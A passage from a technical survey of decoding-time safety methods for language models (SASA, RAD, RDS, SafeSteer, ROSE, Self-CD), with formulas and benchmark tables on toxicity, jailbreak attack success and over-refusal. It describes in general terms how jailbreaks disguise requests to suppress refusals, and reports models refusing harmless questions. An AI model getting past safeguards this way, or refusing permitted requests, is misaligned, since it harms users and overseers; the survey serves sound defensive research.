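Because every scaled margin lies between 0 and 1, the adjustments of two tokens can never differ by more than $B$, and SASA can change the odds between them by a factor of at most $e^B$. The actual change is often much smaller, because the candidates have to share a total of 1. Suppose "die" had a scaled margin of almost 0 in the real example and the other 20 candidates shared the rest equally. Each would then gain $B/20$, and reducing the odds of "die" about tenfold would take a $B$ of about 47. More generally, when $k$ candidates have margins close to their average $\bar m$,

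$$q(t) \approx \frac{1 + m(t) - \bar m}{k},$$

so SASA adds roughly $B/k$ times the margin itself, plus a constant that cancels. This helps explain why Ko and colleagues use values of $B$ from 10 up to 500.

When the margins are far apart, $q$ puts nearly all its weight on one candidate, and even $B = 10$ can multiply that candidate's odds against another token by up to 22,000. At $B = 500$ the bound is too large to matter in practice, and SASA will often just pick the candidate with the highest margin.

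The candidate list is then the main protection for text quality. SASA adjusts only the tokens that nucleus sampling keeps, which in these experiments are the most probable tokens up to a combined probability of 0.9. The output stays within that list however large $B$ is. This also limits SASA, because a token with a probability above 0.9 is the only candidate, so SASA cannot replace it even if it is a swear word.

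### RAD and the cost of scoring candidates

The main baseline is reward-augmented decoding (RAD), from Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023). It uses the same formula but takes the score from a separate model, GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on the Jigsaw comments to rate text. RAD adds $B$ times a candidate's reward to its logit. According to IBM's *RAD*, the documentation of a public implementation, the code limits each toxicity score to between 0 and 1 and subtracts it from 1, so harmless candidates get a reward close to 1.

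The same value of $B$ can have different strengths in RAD and SASA, because RAD's rewards do not have to add up to 1. Twenty harmless candidates could each get a reward near 1 while "die" gets 0, and a $B$ of 2.3 in RAD would then have the same effect as 47 in SASA. In practice RAD also needed values in the hundreds, presumably because competing candidates often have similar rewards.

RAD's reward model also learns to judge unfinished text. For a comment with $l$ tokens and a true rating $\hat\rho$, Deng and Raffel minimise

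$$L = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l} i\,(\rho_i - \hat\rho)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{l} i},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the prediction after the first $i$ tokens. The model has to predict the final rating from every partial comment, with more weight on later tokens. SASA fits its boundary to the final tokens of complete comments but uses it in the middle of sentences, where hidden states may look different.

In both methods, the extra cost comes from having to process each candidate before scoring it. A model calculates the logits for its whole vocabulary from one hidden state, but SASA's margins require a separate hidden state for each candidate. For all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, that would be 32,000 calculations per step. Restricting SASA to the nucleus reduced this to 21 in the "die" example. Ko and colleagues measured the following running times and memory use:

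| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.1 hours, 3.1 GB | 2.9 hours, 15.5 GB |
| SASA | 2.9 hours, 3.8 GB | 3.1 hours, 17.3 GB |
| RAD | 5.5 hours, 4.3 GB | 5.6 hours, 16.7 GB |

SASA added 38% to the running time of GPT-2 Large but only 7% to that of Llama-2-7b. The comparison disadvantages RAD because these runs did not reuse earlier calculations, which RAD's design allows. Deng and Raffel calculated that, with reuse, RAD would multiply the computation needed for decoding by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for LLaMA 65B, since the reward model stays small while the main model grows. SASA puts every candidate through the main model, so it has no such advantage at larger sizes. Ko and colleagues suggest that intervening only once every few tokens would save time but increase toxicity.

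### Results on base models

Ko and colleagues tested SASA on two base models, GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) and Llama-2-7b, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and they scored the toxicity of these with Google's Perspective API. They measured perplexity with a larger model, using GPT-2 XL for GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-70b for Llama-2-7b.

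The hardest test was the "challenging" part of *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of openings that consistently led older models to write something toxic. These are the results for Llama-2-7b, with toxicity measured as expected maximum toxicity:

| $B$ | RAD toxicity | RAD perplexity | SASA toxicity | SASA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.870 | 5.28 | 0.870 | 5.28 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 5.33 | 0.829 | 5.72 |
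| 50 | 0.757 | 5.59 | 0.624 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 0.684 | 5.92 | 0.528 | 7.03 |
| 300 | 0.550 | 6.86 | 0.442 | 7.17 |
| 500 | 0.481 | 7.33 | 0.426 | 7.20 |

At the strongest setting, SASA reached 0.426 and RAD 0.481, and SASA's perplexity was slightly lower. Toxicity probability fell from 97.4% to 44.7% with SASA and to 49.9% with RAD, so nearly half the prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation.

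Because the two methods use $B$ differently, comparing them at equal perplexity makes more sense. At a perplexity of about 5.9, RAD reduced toxicity to 0.684, while SASA's toxicity was near 0.79 (interpolating between its two nearest settings). The two methods had equal toxicity at a perplexity of about 7.0, and SASA's was lower only beyond that. On these prompts, RAD is therefore better for light steering and SASA for heavy steering.

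On 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, RAD did better than SASA over most of the range. With Llama-2-7b, RAD reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.323 to 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.41, while SASA needed a perplexity of 7.34 to reach 0.146. At $B = 500$, however, SASA reached 0.101, lower than any RAD setting in the comparison. With GPT-2 Large, RAD reached 0.114 at a perplexity of 10.05 and SASA reached 0.083 at 12.12. Both did better than DExperts, which had a toxicity of 0.201 and a perplexity of 32.4, though some of the older baseline scores may come from earlier versions of the Perspective API. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that SASA does not always give the better trade-off and depends on how well the model itself represents toxicity.

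SASA also raises perplexity on harmless prompts. At $B = 500$, perplexity rose by 2.45 on the non-toxic prompts (from 5.14 to 7.59) and by only 1.92 on the challenging ones. The challenging prompts might have been expected to show the larger rise, because the evaluating model assigns more probability to offensive text after an offensive opening, and SASA steers away from such text. Much of the loss in fluency therefore probably comes from swapping one harmless word for another, as in the example with "even".

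SASA's clearest success was on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to draw out harmful answers. Expected maximum toxicity for Llama-2-7b fell from 0.468 to 0.142 with SASA and to 0.264 with RAD, and SASA's perplexity was much lower than RAD's (6.3 against 10.5). However, the Perspective API detects offensive language rather than dangerous information, so polite instructions for a crime would get a low toxicity score. Ko and colleagues report no attack success rate, so the result does not show that the answers were harmless.

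Unsteered outputs were least toxic on BOLD, a set of text openings for measuring social bias. On its first 1,000 prompts, unsteered Llama-2-7b had a toxicity probability of 3%, which SASA reduced to 0.3% at $B = 10$ and to 0 at $B = 500$. In a separate comparison, the unsteered model had a toxicity probability of 3.1% on BOLD prompts about actors and 6.6% on those about actresses. SASA reduced both to 0. This removes the gap in measured toxicity, but a model can still describe men and women differently without being toxic.

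Ko and colleagues also compared SASA with self-debiasing, a prompt-based method that adds a description of the unwanted behaviour to the text, checks which words this makes more likely, and suppresses them. On the challenging prompts with GPT-2 Large, self-debiasing at its lightest setting reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.380 at a perplexity of 14.3. SASA is about level with it at that perplexity, since interpolating between SASA's results at $B = 100$ and $B = 300$ also gives a toxicity of about 0.38. Ko and colleagues instead compare self-debiasing's result with SASA's toxicity of 0.267 at a perplexity of 15.4, treating the two perplexities as similar. SASA's advantage is at stronger settings, where self-debiasing reached 0.263 only at a perplexity of 23.5. RAD had better results than both at low perplexity, with a toxicity of 0.383 at 10.3.

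### What SASA misses, and adding a word filter

Most of the toxicity that remains after steering is swearing. On the challenging prompts with Llama-2-7b, SASA at $B = 500$ reduced the probability of threats from 30.8% to 2.4% and of identity attacks from 24.9% to 1.7%. RAD reduced them to 9.9% and 4.4%, respectively. The probability of profanity fell proportionally less, from 92.9% to 38% with SASA and 39.2% with RAD.

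Some of the examples suggest why. One prompt is a complaint about everything "politically correct", and the model's next word was the same swear word at $B = 10$ and at $B = 500$. Either that word was the only candidate left in the nucleus, or the alternatives had no better margins. Another prompt ended in the middle of a swear word, and the model completed it at both settings. Not every flagged text is a real failure, though. The Perspective API also flagged a report of a musician apologising for his past behaviour, because it quoted the insult he had used for himself.

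A word filter is the obvious remedy for swearing. Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a list of 403 banned words, whose probability they set to zero. This is the strongest possible version of a fixed token bias. The results are again for the challenging prompts with Llama-2-7b:

| Setting | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA, $B = 10$ | 0.829 | 94.2% | 5.72 |
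| SASA, $B = 10$, with filter | 0.517 | 49.5% | 14.15 |
| SASA, $B = 500$ | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |
| SASA, $B = 500$, with filter | 0.178 | 8.0% | 19.66 |

Adding the filter removes much of the toxicity that remains even at SASA's strongest setting, but it also more than doubles perplexity. Part of this increase is unavoidable when the banned word is the natural next one, and Ko and colleagues think the rest may reflect a loss of coherence. On its own, the filter would also miss any insult made of ordinary words. SASA at $B = 500$ without the filter produced less toxicity than SASA at $B = 10$ with it, at about half the perplexity.

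### Steering an instruction-tuned model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has been through safety training, but on the challenging prompts it still produced at least one toxic continuation for 89.2% of them. This is less surprising than it sounds. Safety training mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, whereas these prompts are offensive passages for it to continue, and it had 25 attempts at each. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, an earlier version of the paper, list SASA's scores at three strengths, which can be set beside those for the base model Llama-2-7b:

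| $B$ | Llama-2-7b: expected maximum toxicity | Llama-2-7b: toxicity probability | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: expected maximum toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 97.4% | 0.727 | 89.2% |
| 100 | 0.528 | 56.9% | 0.283 | 20.8% |
| 300 | 0.442 | 46.8% | 0.243 | 17.7% |
| 500 | 0.426 | 44.7% | 0.234 | 17.1% |

Expected maximum toxicity fell by 68% in the instruction-tuned model and by 51% in the base model. SASA also beat RAD more clearly than before. At a perplexity of 7.4, SASA's toxicity was 0.283 and RAD's was 0.408.

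SASA was therefore still useful after safety training, at least for this task. But the model's toxicity probability without SASA was 89%, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of how much SASA would help in ordinary conversations, where the same model refuses most harmful requests. Ko and colleagues did not test whether SASA changes those refusals, makes the model refuse harmless requests, or reduces the quality of longer answers. They also did not compare it with a safety prompt, which an instruction-tuned model could have followed.

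Ko and colleagues suggest that SASA works better on the aligned model because its hidden states carry more information about toxicity. Alternatively, safety training may put more harmless words among the likely candidates, which would help any method that chooses between them. The RAD results allow a rough check, because RAD's scores come from GPT-2 Small whichever model it steers. At $B = 300$, RAD reduced toxicity by 37% in Llama-2-7b and by 44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so some of the improvement does not depend on the steered model's hidden states. SASA's reduction at the same setting grew much more, from 49% to 67%, which fits their explanation. But the better hidden states may not come from safety training, since the two models also differ in their original training data, vocabulary and size. Running SASA on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B would show how much of the gain is due to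 alignment.

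## Re-ranking candidate tokens by a harmfulness score

SASA adds its margins to the logits, so a token that was already likely keeps much of its advantage. Root Defence Strategies (RDS) and SafeSteer, a later method for models that read images, use the logits only to shortlist likely tokens. They then choose from the shortlist by the score that a classifier gives each candidate's hidden state.

### How RDS picks a token

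Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Root Defence Strategies*, start from 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to". They record the model's last-layer hidden state at the end of each question. Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which these states vary most (four in their pilot experiments). Let $u$ be the mean of the states and the columns of $V$ be these directions. A logistic regression with weights $W$ and offset $b$ then learns to separate harmful questions, labelled 1, from harmless ones, labelled 0.

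At each generation step, RDS takes the $k$ most probable tokens, finds the hidden state $h(t)$ that would follow each candidate $t$, and outputs the candidate with the highest score:

$$c(t) = W^\top V^\top\big(h(t) - u\big) + b, \qquad x = \arg\max_{t \,\in\, \text{top-}k} c(t).$$

The terms with $u$ and $b$ are the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on how far each candidate's hidden state lies along a single direction, $VW$. This direction is effectively a steering vector, although RDS never adds it to the hidden states.

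The method selects the candidate token with the highest score, even though the classifier gives high scores to harmful questions. The published version, *Root Defense Strategies* (2025), explains that this works because, after a harmful question, tokens that begin a refusal score higher than tokens that begin a harmful answer. A plausible reason is that "I'm sorry" leaves the hidden state close to that of a dangerous question, while the start of a helpful answer looks like ordinary, harmless text. The 2024 version describes the goal as minimising the score, although its selection rule takes the maximum.

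In the pilot experiments, the score was useful only for ordering the candidates. It doesn't measure how harmful a token is, since the openings of harmful answers fell on the harmless side of the boundary and some refusals fell on the harmful side. On a harmless question, the same rule would also favour a refusal if one were on the list.

### What is lost without the logits

In this invented example, a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is". The table shows its three most probable tokens, with scores unrelated to geography. The last two columns use SafeSteer's rule, which samples from a softmax of the scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring token.

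| Candidate | Probability before | Score | After softmax, $k = 3$ | After softmax, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 96% | 0.10 | 30.8% | 49.5% |
| Sydney | 3% | 0.12 | 31.5% | 50.5% |
| knife | 0.01% | 0.30 | 37.7% | not a candidate |

RDS outputs "knife" with $k = 3$ and "Sydney" with $k = 2$, both of which are wrong. With $k = 2$, it picks "Sydney" over "Canberra" because their scores differ by 0.02, even though both words are harmless and "Canberra" is 32 times as probable. If the scores were instead multiplied by 5 and added to the logits, "Canberra" would keep about 96% of the probability.

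A small $k$ limits how bad the choice can get, because even the worst candidate is among the model's most likely tokens. But $k$ fixes the number of candidates regardless of their probabilities. A top-2 list includes "Sydney" however unlikely it is, while SASA's nucleus of 90% would have left "Canberra" as the only candidate. Only $k = 1$ removes the problem entirely, but re-ranking then has no effect because there is only one candidate.

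The same loss affects safety. If a model assigns 98% probability to "Sorry" and 0.5% to "Sure", ordinary decoding will almost always refuse. RDS ignores these probabilities once both tokens are on the candidate list, so a single misranking makes the model answer instead of refusing.

### Results on plain harmful requests

Zeng and colleagues tested RDS on five open-weight models. They compared it with the official safety prompt for Llama 2, which tells the model to be helpful and honest and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from HEx-PHI that each model answered, and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that it refused:

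| Model | Answered, no defence | Answered, safety prompt | Answered, RDS | Refused, no defence | Refused, safety prompt | Refused, RDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89 | 37 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46 | 14 | 4 | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 13 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 88 | 64 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 36 | 12 |

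RDS clearly beat the safety prompt on the two Vicuna models, which have the weakest defences of their own. On the other three models, both methods cut harmful responses to zero but differed in over-refusal, which the safety prompt tripled in Llama 3 and RDS left unchanged. Over-refusal was even higher with Self-Reminder, a shorter prompt that asks for a responsible answer, reaching 96% in Llama 2 and 92% in Llama 3.

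These numbers may make RDS look somewhat better than it is. The researchers drew five answers per request and counted the request as answered if any of the five complied. A model that complies 20% of the time would score 67% on this measure. RDS, as described, always picks the top-scoring candidate, so its five answers should be identical, giving it only one chance to fail where the other methods get five. The refusal measure has a similar bias. It also relies on matching standard refusal phrases, which RDS may avoid. Asked for the best way to steal a car, one model under RDS began "The best way of stealing a car is not advisable". If a harmless question got an answer like this, the measure could miss the refusal.

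The paper also reports results on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests, but the published baseline figures for Vicuna-13B are identical to those for Vicuna-7B. The 2024 version gave much lower figures for Vicuna-13B without a defence (10% and 3%, compared with 22% and 16%), so the match may be a copying error.

The classifier was weakest on harmless questions that sound dangerous. On AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and a set of ordinary harmless questions, its AUC was at least 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random harmful question scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.) On XSTest, its AUC ranged from 0.65 for Llama 2 to 0.89 for Qwen2. RDS still handled one such question better than the prompts did. When asked how to steal a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto 4, the model explained how under RDS, with a remark about legality, but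 refused under every other defence in the comparison.

The quality of harmless answers fell slightly. On Just-Eval, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 5, the average went from 4.49 to 4.38 for Vicuna-13B and from 4.63 to 4.42 for Llama 2. The comparison does not include the safety prompt.

### Where the speed comes from

Like SASA, RDS needs a hidden state for each candidate. It predicts this state from the previous state and the candidate's embedding, which avoids running the full model on each candidate. The prediction comes from a small network, with one fully connected layer and one decoder layer, taken from EAGLE, a method for faster generation. In speculative decoding, the family of methods that includes EAGLE, such predictions serve as drafts that the full model checks. The formulas for RDS include no such check. The full model reads the prompt, and the small network produces every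 hidden state after that.

RDS raised Llama 2's speed from 42 to 98 tokens per second because it uses a small EAGLE network in place of most of the model. When Zeng and colleagues used the full model instead, the speed fell to 21, so re-ranking by itself halves the speed. The small network made little difference to safety, with Vicuna-7B answering 16% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests with it and 12% without it. The drawback is that each model needs its own EAGLE network, which has to be trained first.

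### RDS under jailbreak attacks

A later test by another team was far less favourable. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, ran RDS as a baseline for their own method, LADE, which blocks requests on the basis of the first token's probabilities. They used 304 prompts from five jailbreak attacks, which disguise a harmful request or surround it with text that makes a refusal less likely. Pooling their counts gives these attack success rates:

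| Model | No defence | RDS | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 11.2% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.6% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 33.9% | 41.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% | 35.2% | 0% |

RDS made all four models less safe, while a two-sentence prompt stopped every attack on three of them. The classifier was trained on short, plain questions, so its ranking may be unreliable on long adversarial prompts. RDS chooses between the candidates by this ranking alone, so the model's tendency to refuse no longer affects the choice. A bad ranking would do little harm if the logits still counted.

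The Self-Reminder prompt also led Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 372 of 500 ordinary MMLU questions, compared with 6 under RDS and 1 with no defence. Qwen3-8B refused 7 with the prompt and 6 without a defence. RDS also caused over-refusal in this test, raising Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 17 to 87 out of about 250, whereas Zeng and colleagues had found no increase.

The two papers also report conflicting results for plain requests. Lee and colleagues found that RDS slightly increased the number of HEx-PHI requests answered in five of six models, for example from 15 to 26 out of 300 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But on AdvBench, it cut that model's harmful answers from 316 out of 520 to none. The starting figure of 316 is strange, since Zeng and colleagues found that the same undefended model answered 1%. The teams used different classifiers to judge the answers, and probably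 different settings, so their absolute numbers are hard to compare. The jailbreak comparison uses the same judge and prompts within each model, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. However, the team that ran it has a competing method, and nobody has published a repeat.

Lee and colleagues measured about 3.1 seconds per input for RDS with Llama 3, compared with 1.6 for SafeDecoding. Zeng and colleagues had found SafeDecoding to be the slower of the two. Time per input also depends on how long each answer is.

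### SafeSteer for models that read images

The multimodal *SafeSteer* (2026) shares three authors with the published version of RDS and applies the same idea to models that take both text and images. (NVIDIA's *SafeSteer* from 2025, which adds a vector for each category of harm to the hidden states, is a different method with the same name.) Its probe is again a logistic regression on four principal components of the last-layer hidden state. At each step, the model computes a hidden state for each of the top $k$ candidates, and SafeSteer samples the next token from

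$$P'(t) = \frac{e^{c(t)}}{\sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top-}k} e^{c(u)}}.$$

The logits do not appear here either. When a request is harmful, refusals again score higher than harmful answers, so the softmax gives them a higher probability, but a candidate with a slightly lower score now has a reasonable chance of being chosen.

Images add a further problem. When the harmful content was in the picture, the hidden state lay closer to the harmless examples than when the same content was in the text. SafeSteer corrects for this with a vector between the mean state for image-based attacks, $\mu_{\text{img}}$, and the mean for harmful text with a blank image, $\mu_{\text{txt}}$. If the probe classifies a request as harmful, the method shifts the hidden state at the end of the prompt:

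$$\bar h_0 = h_0 + \lVert h_0 - \mu_{\text{txt}} \rVert\,(\mu_{\text{txt}} - \mu_{\text{img}}).$$

The paper prints the difference in the bracket the other way round, which would push the state away from harmful text and defeat the stated purpose. The step size is also odd, because the shift would move a request exactly at $\mu_{\text{img}}$ to $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ only if the two means were a distance of 1 apart. Scaling the vector to length 1 would fix this.

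The experiments used three models. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench contain attacks that use images. The refusal rate is measured on safe instructions with safe images from VLGuard, and MM-Vet tests general ability.

| Model | Method | Attack success, FigStep | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless refused, VLGuard | Accuracy, MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | None | 42.8% | 37.6% | 15.8% | 31.0% |
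| LLaVA-1.5-7b | SafeSteer | 23.4% | 30.4% | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 35.2% | 15.1% | 21.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SafeSteer | 1.8% | 1.8% | 15.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | None | 12.6% | 2.7% | 22.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | SafeSteer | 0.6% | 0.7% | 11.3% | 56.0% |

Attack success fell in every case, by a wide margin in the Qwen models. The effect on usefulness is less clear. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 5 points in two models but rose by 9 in the third, though there is no reason to expect this method to raise accuracy. The harmless examples in the paper's pilot dataset also came from MM-Vet, so if the probe was trained on them, the accuracy test isn't independent. The refusal rates again depend on matching phrases such as "I'm sorry".

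The paper does not compare SafeSteer with a plain safety prompt. The closest baseline is MRD, which analyses an input's risks and adds its observations to the prompt. On FigStep, MRD raised attack success to 49.6% in Qwen2.5-VL and lowered it to 6.6% in Qwen3-VL. SafeSteer did better on both models. ECSO, which rewrites images as text when an answer looks unsafe, did better than SafeSteer on MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA (26.6%).

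SafeSteer slowed Qwen2.5-VL by only 5%, from 98 to 93 tokens per second, and the probe took about two minutes to train. The slowdown is probably small because only a few steps need the probe. Applying it to more tokens did not noticeably improve safety, because a refusal usually starts within the first few words and the model then continues it without the probe.

### When no safe token is on the list

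Both methods can choose a safe token only if it is among the $k$ candidates. If a jailbreak has pushed every refusal token below rank $k$, re-ranking can only pick the least harmful way of complying. Each step has a new list of candidates, so a later token can still steer the answer away from complying, as in the reply about stealing a car.

SafeSteer's image vector is partly meant to address this limit by bringing refusals onto the list before the probe re-ranks it. Tests of the two parts fit that explanation in two of the three models. In LLaVA, the probe alone lowered attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 37.6% to 35.6% and the vector alone lowered it to 35.1%, but both together lowered it to 30.4%. In Qwen3-VL, each part alone barely changed the rate (2.6% and 2.5%, from 2.7%), but both together lowered it to 0.7%. Qwen2.5-VL was the exception, since either part alone lowered the rate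 from 15.1% to below 3%.

A larger $k$ would let in more refusal tokens, but also more tokens like "knife". *SafeSteer* tested values from 5 to 20 and found that small ones worked best, which it attributes to the Qwen models already ranking safe tokens near the top.

The limit also applies to harmless requests. If all the likely openings are refusals, re-ranking can only choose among them. Zeng and colleagues name this as a weakness of RDS, and it may be why Llama 2 refused 64% of the harmless XSTest questions both with and without RDS.

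## Contrasting next-token distributions: ROSE, Self-CD and SafeInfer

So far the logit adjustments have come from hidden states, word counts or a separate model. A prompt can supply one too. Run the model on the same request twice, once with a safety prompt and once without, and subtract one set of logits from the other. The difference gives every token a number for how much the prompt raises or lowers its score in this context. With $z^s$ for the logits under the safety prompt and $z^0$ for those without it, a user can then choose

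$$z(\lambda) = z^0 + \lambda\,(z^s - z^0).$$

Deleting the prompt is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 0$, and keeping it is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1$. The contrast also allows values in between, which weaken the prompt's effect, values above 1, which exaggerate it, and negative values, which reverse it. For example, if the prompt multiplies the ratio of the probability of "Sorry" to that of "Sure" by four, $\lambda = 2$ multiplies it by sixteen.

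Contrasting two prompts takes a second forward pass for every token, because the model has to process the text under each prompt. It keeps a separate key-value cache for each and appends the chosen token to both sequences. This still takes less compute than SASA, which needs a hidden state for each candidate token, and it requires only the full list of logits, not access to the layers.

### ROSE: subtracting a reversed prompt

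Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, compare the safety prompt with its opposite instead of with no prompt. Their reversed prompt describes an unhelpful and dishonest assistant that must answer every question regardless of morality or law. ROSE (reverse prompt contrastive decoding) subtracts a multiple of the logits $z^r$ under this prompt:

$$z = z^s - \alpha z^r = (1-\alpha)\left[z^s + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(z^s - z^r)\right].$$

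In the second form, the bracket contains the safety-prompted logits plus a multiple of the difference between the two prompts' logits. $\alpha$ sets that multiple, which is 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the default for written answers, and 2.3 at $\alpha = 0.7$, the default for multiple-choice questions. The factor in front flattens the distribution, as a higher temperature would. This doesn't affect Zhong and colleagues' results, because they use greedy decoding, but it would affect sampled text.

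In this invented example, the model has to answer a harmful request:

| Token | Logit, safety prompt | Logit, reversed prompt | ROSE, $\alpha = 0.5$ | ROSE, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 3 | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Sorry | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| zas | −6 | −9 | −1.5 | 3 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, "Sorry" overtakes "Sure", as intended. At $\alpha = 1$, only the difference between the prompts counts, and the fragment "zas" wins because it is even less likely under the reversed prompt than under the safety prompt. ROSE's pseudocode does not limit the choice to plausible tokens, which would exclude "zas". Even at $\alpha = 0.5$, sampling would pick "zas" 2.8% of the time, up from 0.008%. This fits Zhong and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B, a Llama 2 model with instruction training but no separate safety training. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test rose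 as $\alpha$ increased to 0.7 and fell at 1.1.

The main results for written answers come from the two Alpaca models. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful questions that ChatGPT judged safe (for XSTest, the percentage of harmful questions refused):

| Test | 7B, reversed prompt | 7B, safety prompt | 7B, ROSE | 13B, reversed prompt | 13B, safety prompt | 13B, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
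| DangerousQA | 24.0 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 18.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 36.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 26.4 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
| XSTest, harmful half | 63.0 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

ROSE adds 7.5 to 14 points on top of a safety prompt, but the prompt itself contributed more. Alpaca-7B scored 25% on DangerousQA without a system prompt. The safety prompt raised that by 44 points, and ROSE's contrast raised it by another 7.5.

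It is less clear whether the gains come from suppressing harmful answers. As a control, the researchers replaced the reversed prompt with a nonsense prompt about a juggler who smells of pineapple. On CValues, a Chinese multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour, Alpaca-7B's accuracy was 68.8% with the safety prompt alone, 72.5% with ROSE, and 71.7% with the nonsense prompt in place of the reversed one. The nonsense version therefore achieved about four fifths of ROSE's gain. One possible reason is that subtracting any second set of logits cancels biases unrelated to the question, such as a preference for one answer letter. On SafetyBench, another multiple-choice test, the nonsense prompt didn't help, while ROSE gained 0.5 points in English and 1.2 in Chinese.

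Another control subtracted the logits computed without a system prompt, which amplifies the effect of the ordinary safety prompt. It improved the result on CValues (71.4%) but lowered accuracy on the English part of SafetyBench from 60.2% to 55.1%, so amplifying a safety prompt does not always help.

The gains were also uneven in models with more safety training. On CValues, ROSE raised Llama-2-7B-Chat from 75.8% to 79.6%, but Qwen-chat-7B only from 89.19% to 89.25%. ROSE also raised scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 5 to 6 points for Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B. Zhong and colleagues report results only for the harmful half of XSTest, so we can't tell from them how many harmless questions ROSE makes a model refuse.

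### Self-CD: subtracting the safety prompt's effect

Over-refusal is the problem that Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, set out to solve. They found that Llama 2 and Vicuna pay about as much attention to "kill" in a question about a Python process as in one about a person, and that a safety prompt strengthens this habit. Their method, self-contrastive decoding (Self-CD), measures the prompt's effect and takes it away:

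$$z = z^s - \alpha\,(z^s - z^0).$$

In the notation above, $\lambda = 1 - \alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula reduces to $z^0$, the model without the safety prompt, and the measured refusal rates there are identical to those without a prompt. The default is $\alpha = 2.5$, or $\lambda = -1.5$, so by default Self-CD pushes the model further from refusal than deleting the safety prompt would.

The percentages of harmless XSTest questions that five of the eight models refused were:

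| Model | Safety prompt | No prompt | Prompt that puts helpfulness first | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54.4 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 59.6 | 39.6 | 31.2 | 9.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.8 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| InternLM-7B | 44.8 | 39.2 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

For Vicuna and Mistral, deleting the safety prompt brings most of the benefit and saves a forward pass. But the Llama 2 models' over-refusal comes largely from training, and the negative $\lambda$ cuts their refusals to about a quarter of the rate without the safety prompt.

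These figures are somewhat optimistic, since Shi and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 2.5$ after comparing values on the same XSTest questions. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals fell from 38.0% at $\alpha = 1$ to 10.0% at 2.5, then rose to 17.2% at 3. On OKTest, which was not used in that comparison, the improvement over no prompt was smaller, from 22.3% to 15.3%. A milder setting also looks useful. At $\alpha = 0.5$, which keeps half of the prompt's effect, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 38.8% of the XSTest questions, almost as few as without the prompt.

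Shi and colleagues compared pairs of answers to harmful questions, with and without Self-CD, and found them nearly equally harmless for four models, even though pushing away from refusal on every request ought to make a model less safe. Refusal may be so much more likely than compliance on clearly harmful requests that the adjustment doesn't change the first word. But paired comparisons don't give an attack success rate, and the questions were not jailbreaks, for which that margin is likely to be much smaller.

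ROSE and Self-CD each shift the next-token distribution in a fixed direction, whatever the request. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that no such fixed rule can both reduce over-refusal and keep a model safe, because harmful and harmless requests need opposite adjustments. SCANS handles this problem by choosing the sign of its vector for each request.

### SafeDecoding: contrasting with a fine-tuned copy

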